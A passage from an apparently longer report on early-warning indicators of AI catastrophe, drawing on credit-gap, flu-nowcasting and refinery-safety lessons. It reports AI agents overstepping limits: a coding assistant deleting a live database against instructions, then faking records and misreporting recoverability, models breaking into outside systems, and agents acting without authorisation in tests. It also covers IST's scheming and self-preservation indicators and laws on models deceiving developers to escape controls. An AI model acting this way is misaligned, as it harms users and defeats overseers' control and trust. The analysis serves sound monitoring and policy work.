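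The economists also calculated these scores from the same crises they had used to choose the thresholds. Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo of the International Monetary Fund later tested how well the 1998 method would have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997. They found that its forecasts were somewhat informative but not reliable, and that two rival models did worse.

### The credit gap

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators adopted such an indicator, the *credit-to-GDP gap*, in the international rules known as Basel III. The gap is the amount that households and companies owe, as a percentage of a country's annual output, minus the long-run trend of that percentage. A large gap suggests that lending has grown faster than the economy can support.

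The rules use the gap as a guide to how much extra capital banks should hold, as a percentage of their assets weighted by risk:

extra capital = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8, for gaps between 2 and 10 percentage points.

The Basel guide for countercyclical capital buffers suggests no extra capital when a country's credit-to-GDP ratio is less than 2 percentage points above its long-term trend, and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when it is more than 10 points above. Between those thresholds the suggested amount rises in proportion to the gap, so a gap of 6 points would call for 1.25%. Regulators can depart from the guide.

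Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, who developed the indicator, usually require a threshold to catch at least two thirds of crises within the following three years, so the indicator may miss up to a third by design. Among the thresholds that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the fewest false alarms.

The gap depends on a trend, and nobody can be sure of a trend while it is still under way. Suppose an economist estimates each year's trend by averaging that year with the two years before it and the two years after it. If the current year is year 3, the figures for years 4 and 5 do not exist yet, so the economist averages only years 1 to 3. Two countries with the same figures for those three years can end up with very different gaps for year 3 once the later figures arrive.

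| | Credit as % of GDP, years 1 to 5 | Gap for year 3, as seen in year 3 | Gap for year 3, as seen in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit keeps growing | 100, 104, 114, 124, 128 | 8 points | 0 points |
| Credit collapses | 100, 104, 114, 96, 86 | 8 points | 14 points |

In year 3, when a regulator had to decide, the gap was 8 points in both countries. It seems to separate them perfectly only with hindsight. The Basel calculation uses a more complex statistical filter than an average, but later data change its trend for the same reason.

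Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that later revisions to the US credit-to-GDP gap were as large as the gap itself. The revisions came mainly from re-estimating the trend at the end of the series, rather than from corrections to the credit figures. A test of past warnings that uses today's data therefore relies on gap values that nobody had at the time.

The gap can still be useful. Even if later revisions are large, it can do well in tests that avoid hindsight by estimating the trend at each date only from data up to that date. In the United Kingdom, the gap gave advance warning of past crises, and the revisions seem to have mattered little. But Quast finds that the Basel gaps remain unreliable and that frequent revisions can damage a regulator's credibility. For example, a bank that had to raise capital because of a gap of 8 points will object when the gap for that year is revised to zero.

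False alarms can also occur when a country liberalises its banks or more of its people begin to borrow, because credit can then grow faster than output for years without becoming dangerous. In several emerging economies, such changes make it hard to tell a healthy expansion from a risky one.

Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether an alarm was false. China's credit-to-GDP gap reached about 30 points in early 2016, three times the level at which the Basel guide calls for the maximum extra capital. China had no general banking crisis in the next three years. The alarm may have been false, or the government's tighter control of lending from 2017 may have averted a crisis.

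Confounding produced many of the credit gap's false alarms, and lag made the damage worse. The lag is longer than the delay in publication, because a credit figure may be available within months, but the trend needed to interpret it takes years to become clear.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to track flu with less delay. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, but typically with a delay of about two weeks. People search for symptoms as soon as they feel ill, so Google used searches to estimate the CDC's figure almost immediately.

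The original model was a single line fitted to past data:

logit(I) = a + b × logit(Q), where logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)].

I is the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, and Q is the share of Google searches that used any of 45 terms. Google's engineers chose those terms by comparing 50 million candidates with 1,152 data points (128 weekly figures for each of nine regions).

With 50 million candidate search terms, some will match by accident. If one unrelated term in a million followed the flu figures closely, there would be 50 false matches, more than the number of terms Google used. Searches about high school basketball, for example, matched well because the season falls in winter, and the engineers removed them by hand. Less obvious winter terms may have remained. In 2009, when the H1N1 pandemic spread outside the usual flu season, the model missed it completely, and Google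 revised the model that year.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the revised version of Google Flu Trends gave estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The estimates exceeded the CDC's figure by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season and were more than double it at one point in 2012–13.

The usual explanation for the overestimates was that alarming news stories had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but the overestimates lasted more than two years, and the 2009 version of the model had handled earlier flu scares. They think changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, so someone who looked up the flu might next search for treatments. In February 2012 it reported listing possible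 diagnoses for searches such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could produce more flu-related searches from the same number of ill people. The evidence is indirect, because Google never published the model's 45 search terms, but searches for flu treatments and for the difference between a cold and the flu rose and fell with the model's errors.

Confounding therefore did more damage than the two-week delay the system was built to avoid would have done. Even CDC figures that were three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu than Google's model did. Lazer and colleagues compared three methods by mean absolute error, the average size of a miss in either direction.

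| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures, adjusted for the season | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

The method that combined Google's flu estimates with CDC figures also used Google's recent errors, since an overestimate one week usually meant another the next. Its error was 52% lower than that of Google's estimates alone and 25% lower than that of the CDC figures alone. The searches contained information about flu that the CDC figures did not yet have, but using it required correcting the search estimates against a slower, more trustworthy count.

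The Loss of Control Observatory's count of AI incidents has a similar weakness, since a change in how X displays or recommends posts could change how many screenshots people share. The Observatory has no equivalent of the CDC figures to reveal such an error.

### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that a very low rate of personal injuries had given BP a misleading picture of the danger. The rate is

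injury rate = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 / hours worked,

where 200,000 hours is a year's work for 100 full-time employees. BP added deaths to the official formula, but counted each death the same as an injury. At a site with 1,800 full-time workers, a death and a cut that needed stitches would each raise the rate by 0.056.

Most recordable injuries come from falls and other ordinary accidents. *Process safety*, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases, involves different equipment and mistakes. Suppose a refinery has 20 ordinary injuries and one injury from a leak. If safer ladders cut the ordinary injuries to 14 while leak injuries double to two, the total still falls 24%, from 21 to 16. The injury rate also excludes leaks that hurt nobody.

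Other BP figures suggested that process safety was getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, escapes of material from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 a year to 607. The share of process-safety tasks completed fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. The refinery's process-safety manager said this share dropped after BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses in 2003. In March 2004, a pipe ruptured and caused a $30 million fire, and in May a contractor died in a fall. In July, local managers nevertheless reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting executive.

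Two more workers died at BP's Texas City refinery in September 2004. A senior safety executive later told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that BP's leaders had considered intervening further at the refinery but had not done so because injury rates had improved. On 15 March 2005, the refinery's safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

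One instrument failed in a similar way on the day of the explosion. Workers were filling a 170-foot tower whose level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. The gauge could be informative at normal levels, but it was useless far above them. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid had reached 158 feet, while the control room's display showed 7.9 feet.

Dilution was the main problem with the injury rate, because ordinary accidents dominated it. Confounding was another, since campaigns about work rules and personal behaviour could lower the rate even if no pipes were repaired. The regulator, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, relied on the same kind of figure. It concentrated its inspections on sites with many injuries, which left less attention for rare catastrophes.

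An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, similarly concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for acceptable process safety (quoted in Izundu). The panel also warned that a long period without an accident can make people complacent (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

### What the investigators wanted measured

Both investigations recommended separate indicators for process safety, including leading indicators (such as overdue equipment inspections) and lagging indicators (such as leaks and near misses). The American Petroleum Institute published a four-tier standard for such indicators in 2010, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025).

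| Tier | What it counts | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with the greatest consequences | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure or level beyond its safe limit | Within a site |
| 4 | Whether people do the required work, such as inspections and training | Within a site |

Several of these are also attribution-free. A release above a set quantity counts whether a corroded pipe or a tired operator caused it. The investigators asked BP to count events that can lead to an explosion, not to give up simple counts. The earliest and most frequent of those events are in tiers 3 and 4, which the public does not see.

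Better indicators also have to change what managers pay attention to. EHS Today reports that the Chemical Safety Board found the same focus on injury rates at BP and its drilling contractor, Transocean, before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

However, Texas City doesn't show how often low injury rates are misleading. Investigators studied the refinery because it exploded, and an unknown number of other refineries with low injury rates were as safe as they seemed. It is also unknown how often a high leak count is a false alarm, since a refinery could have 600 leaks a year for a decade without a major explosion.

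### Calibrating an indicator without a catastrophe

Economists could compare their indicators with dozens of crises, and Google could compare its estimates with a new official figure every week. No such record exists for AI catastrophes on the scale that forecasters ask about. If an indicator gave an alarm before each of 26 crises, we could be 95% confident that its true hit rate was at least 89%, but if only one crisis had occurred and the indicator gave an alarm before it, that lower bound would be 5%.

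Financial crises were also common in the countries studied, which made each alarm more likely to be right. An alarm from the real exchange rate raised the probability of a crisis from 28% to 67%. An equally accurate alarm for a danger with a 1% probability would raise it to only 5%.

An indicator's track record can also go out of date. Google's flu model lost much of its accuracy after the company changed its search engine, and AI developers change their products at least as often. Weekly CDC figures exposed Google's error within a season or two, but an error in an indicator of AI catastrophe could go unnoticed until the catastrophe happened.

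Quiet periods can still show how often an indicator gives false alarms. If it gives an alarm in 5% of them, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.05 = 20, even if it would catch every catastrophe. An alarm could then raise the probability of a danger from 1% to at most 17%. This calculation assumes that people can recognise a quiet period, which they cannot always do. January 2026 seemed quiet until August, when Anthropic discovered that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation's systems.

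Quiet periods are much less useful for interpreting an indicator's silence. For the same indicator, the likelihood ratio of silence is P(not Y | E) / 0.95. The numerator is the share of catastrophes the indicator would miss, which could be anything from 0 to 1 because no catastrophes are on record. Silence could therefore rule out the danger completely or leave its probability at about 1%.

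## Can these indicators be repaired, or must causes be assigned?

Even without past catastrophes to learn from, the people who run a dashboard can improve its indicators. They can divide a count by the amount of use to deal with confounding, narrow a total to the part closest to the danger to deal with dilution, or combine several series to deal with false alarms. These repairs don't deal with lag. Nowcasting can allow for reports that arrive late, but not for incidents that nobody ever reports.

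### Rates and narrower totals

Dividing the number of events by exposure, such as the number of runs, corrects for growth in use. It doesn't correct for changes in how many events a database records, and the resulting rates can show a change in danger only if the tasks and conditions are similar. In 2026 Anthropic found three intrusions in 141,006 of its test runs, or about two per 100,000. In AISI's July test, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. That rate is almost 4,000 times Anthropic's, but AISI's conditions were unusually permissive.

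Counting one type of incident separately keeps variation in the total from hiding a change in that type. Suppose a database records 300 incidents a month, and in three of them an AI agent breaks into somebody else's system. If break-ins rise to nine, the total rises by six, which is only about a third of its standard deviation (√300 ≈ 17) and too small to notice. In a separate count of break-ins, chance alone would produce nine or more in only about 0.4% of months.

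A drawback of a narrow count is that someone has to sort the incidents. Sorting them by what happened, such as whether an agent entered a system without permission, leaves less room for disagreement than sorting them by why it happened. A narrow count also misses dangers that its categories don't cover.

### Three signals or one?

Combining indicators can turn several weak signals into a strong one. Suppose a danger has a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and three indicators all raise an alarm. Each alarm has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the indicators are independent, meaning that once we know whether the danger is near, one alarm tells us nothing about the others, we can multiply the ratios:

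(1 / 19) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 / 19.

Odds of 8 to 19 are a probability of 8 / 27, or about 30%.

Now suppose all three indicators follow AI investment. When investment booms, companies buy more chips, use more electricity and sell more AI services, which leads to more incidents. If they always move together, the second and third alarms add no information, and the odds rise only to 2 to 19, a probability of about 10%.

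Adding more boom-driven indicators doesn't help, because together they can show at most that a boom is under way. If a boom occurs in 80% of cases where the danger is near and 40% of cases where it is not, their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, however many there are.

Real dashboards probably lie between these extremes. Berkeley Lab calculates its electricity estimate from chip shipments, so the two series carry nearly the same information. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals, and they rate trends in computing power and capital investment as two of the most robust. But investment pays for the computing power, so multiplying the two likelihood ratios would count much of the evidence twice. They also find it significant that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI.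 That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experts, traders and modellers have all been watching the same AI systems improve.

Quiet periods offer a partial test of whether two indicators are independent. If each gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet months, independent indicators should both give one in about 1% of them. If the false alarms coincide in 8%, the indicators probably share a cause. Without a record of real dangers, nobody can check whether the indicators would also be related when a danger is near.

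### Any alarm, or all of them?

A dashboard also needs a rule for turning several readings into one decision. An OR rule raises an alarm when any indicator crosses its threshold, while an AND rule requires all of them to do so. The table assumes a 5% starting probability that the danger is near and three independent indicators, each of which crosses its threshold 80% of the time if the danger is near and 40% of the time if it is not.

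| Rule | Missed alarms | False alarms | Danger after an alarm | Danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 20% | 40% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| OR: any of the three | 0.8% | 78.4% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| At least two of the three | 10.4% | 35.2% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| AND: all three | 48.8% | 6.4% | 29.6% | 2.7% |

The OR rule almost never misses a danger, but it gives a false alarm in more than three quarters of quiet periods, and its value of information is lower than that of one indicator alone. The AND rule removes most false alarms but misses almost half of the dangers. Requiring two alarms out of three produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single indicator.

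If the three indicators share one driver and always move together, every rule gives the same results as one indicator alone.

The rules also differ in speed. An AND rule cannot raise an alarm until the slowest figure is published. If one of the three were Berkeley Lab's electricity estimate, which has a publication lag of 17.5 months, the other two could cross their thresholds more than a year before the dashboard raised an alarm. An OR rule can raise one as soon as any published figure crosses its threshold.

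### Choosing signs from a causal graph

None of these repairs shows whether an indicator is related to the danger. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose working backwards from the danger to find early signs of it, which they call "canaries" after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Their method has three steps.

1. Interview experts about the milestones that would have to come before the event. Each expert answers only from their own field. Machine-learning researchers describe the limits of their methods, for example, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack.
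2. Bring the experts together to draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B.
3. Pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and the bottlenecks that block the only route to something important.

In one example, about voter manipulation, they suggest interviewing people who run online influence campaigns about what limits them. If interviewees said that voters stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot, language experts would map the abilities a more convincing bot needs. An ability that many of the others depend on, perhaps recognising the emotion in a message, would be the canary.

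Cremer and Whittlestone also drew a graph for AI that matches an average adult on economically useful tasks, using earlier interviews with 25 experts. The graph produced three candidates, including flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and update it as new information arrives. But Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, so this was an illustration rather than a test of whether a group of experts could agree.

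A graph like this would also help with combining indicators, because it would show which ones share a driver. Chip sales and electricity use would both have an arrow from investment.

The method has several drawbacks, most of which Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge. One missing arrow can change which milestone looks important. They prefer a low bar for canaries, which means accepting more false alarms. Progress may follow a canary so quickly that nobody has time to respond, and a good map of milestones could help developers reach them sooner. A forecasting question about flexible memory is also much harder to settle than one about the number of chips, because someone has to decide when a system has flexible memory.

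### Potential signs and documented cases

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has adapted a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) distinguishes an *indicator*, a behaviour that could signal a coming loss of control, from an *indication*, a documented case of that behaviour. Listing the indicators in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that some event had been a sign all along.

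The list has seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift from intended behaviour. Unlike a rise in electricity use, each is a possible step towards losing control.

Documented cases determine a warning level from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments, or two or more indicators in the same system. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down.

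One of IST's examples shows how hard it is to apply the levels. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that the data could not be restored. As an isolated incident in real use, this belongs at Level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret it as deception and a rudimentary form of self-preservation, which would put it at Level 3. It also involved concealment and harm, which are both in the description of Level 4.

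Whether a level has been reached depends on whether it requires all of its conditions or only one. The framework leaves this unclear because it joins some conditions with "and/or" and separates others with semicolons. If one condition is enough, a single deleted database justifies Level 4, the second-highest level. If all are required, many such cases could occur without the world reaching Level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. They also warn that control could be lost in a way nobody foresaw, and that the systems may already be in wide use by Level 4.

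### Capability tests and company records

Capability evaluations test whether a model could be used to do harm, so nobody has to wait for a harm and then argue about its cause. Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy should respond to these evaluations for this reason. In their view, a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy access to it.

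But leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years, and questions leak into training data. Evaluators can keep some questions secret or replace them every month, though changing the questions makes it harder to compare this year's score with last year's.

A test result also needs a threshold and a planned response. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked the published safety policies of 12 AI companies for "if-then" commitments, in which a measured level of risk triggers a measured level of protection. The median company scored 18% across 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover written commitments, and the companies' practice may be better or worse.

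According to Sarma and colleagues, some of the most informative indicators of AI speeding up AI research are mostly proprietary. These include records of how many experiments AI agents run, how those experiments fail, and how much of the code and experimental design the agents produce. The researchers want AI companies to collect these figures in a standard format that the companies could later share with regulators. A company has little reason to go first, since its figures could help competitors or attract regulation.

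Even these figures need interpretation. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast. AI might then write nearly all the code, but the project would still take 0.60 + 0.04 = 64% of the original time, so research would be only about 1.6 times as fast. A dashboard that showed only AI's share of the code would greatly exaggerate the speedup in research.

Better data may not end the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about risk. They also doubt that thresholds should trigger automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, but none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically.

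### Who decides what AI caused?

The dispute over Amazon's December 2025 outage remains unsettled. In a public reply to the Financial Times, Amazon blamed user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". The AI Incident Database still lists the outage, as *Incidente 1442* (2026), because journalists had reported that the coding tool Kiro was involved. The entry also records Amazon's denial.

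Both accounts could be true. If the press reports are right, the outage would not have happened had Kiro left the system alone, or had engineers restricted what it could change. Under a "but for" test, Kiro's action and the lack of restrictions are therefore both causes, but the test can't be used to determine which matters more.

The two sides also describe the harm differently. The OECD monitor's explanation, which an AI system wrote, describes the outage as a disruption of critical infrastructure. Amazon says it affected one tool that shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The OECD entry lists at least two outages, while Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud service "entirely false". Simply counting outages would avoid the argument about Kiro, but would still require agreement on what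 counts as an outage.

Outsiders lack the evidence to settle the matter. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that Amazon never released its internal report on the cause, and that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. The Decoder adds that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To check this claim about rates, outsiders would need to know how many changes engineers made with and without AI, how many of each went wrong, and whether engineers gave the AI tools easier or harder jobs.

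Companies have legal reasons to keep such records private. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expected companies and governments to contribute their own incident data, but after eight years most of that sharing has not happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that a lawyer suing a company would want to find a frank written account of what went wrong. He suggests that governments begin by collecting data on security incidents, which are less contentious because there are long-established systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities.

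An independent investigator could get past some of this secrecy. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends an agency modelled on the boards that investigate transport accidents. Such an agency would be more useful for learning how to prevent the next accident than for early warning, because investigations can take years. The Chemical Safety Board's report on the Texas City refinery came out two years after the explosion. Even the database's entry on the Amazon outage, which contains no verdict, dates from 5 April 2026, about 16 weeks after the event.

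### What the law makes companies report

Sidhu and colleagues compare three new laws that require companies to report serious incidents.

| | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | An AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
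| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or loss of control of the model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
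| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition as California's, after an amendment in 2026 | – |

New York's earlier version tied its definition to much greater harm: the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion of damage. The definition it now shares with California includes some cases of deception, so it can apply before anyone has been hurt.

These definitions still require someone to assign a cause, and the company has to do it first. If it concludes that a user's mistake led to the harm, it may decide it has nothing to report. Under the European template, companies give only the likely cause in an initial report and the definitive one in a final report.

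The deadlines don't limit the whole delay either. California's 15 days start when an incident is discovered, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. That tip would almost certainly fall outside the law anyway, since it injured nobody and did not deceive Anthropic.

The public will see little of what California collects. According to the news organisation CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public-records request, and the versions sent to legislators may omit trade secrets. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* also requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which are also confidential. The public can still expect an annual report on the incidents the state has reviewed.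 The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date.

A forecaster could use a total from that annual report, but it might not stay comparable from year to year. A section of the law, reproduced by CounselStack, lets a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require reports to California. If Congress or a federal agency introduced such a rule, California's count could fall while the number of incidents stayed the same.

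None of this supplies the missing denominators. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a California report must give the date and nature of an incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. It doesn't have to include how many tasks the model had carried out. The state does better with self-driving cars, whose makers must report both collisions and mileage.

### What outside assessors may publish

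Outside assessors can see records that no law makes public. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) describes access to the companies' most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR also says that, except where noted, the companies had not removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

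METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also assesses Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research. The reviewers drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They try to mark each conclusion that depends on private evidence, so readers know which ones they cannot check.

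Late in 2026, two companies made such access more permanent. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations may publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

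These assessors are better placed than any state agency to supply denominators, because they may be able to see how many tasks the agents do and how often the monitors raise an alert. But their right to publish an assessment doesn't oblige anyone to publish usage figures, and a company could treat those figures as confidential. METR's pilot also covered only one month. To show a trend, assessors would have to return to the same companies and count the same things over the same kinds of task. For example, they could report how many times agents exceeded their permissions per million tasks, without deciding whether AI had caused a harm.
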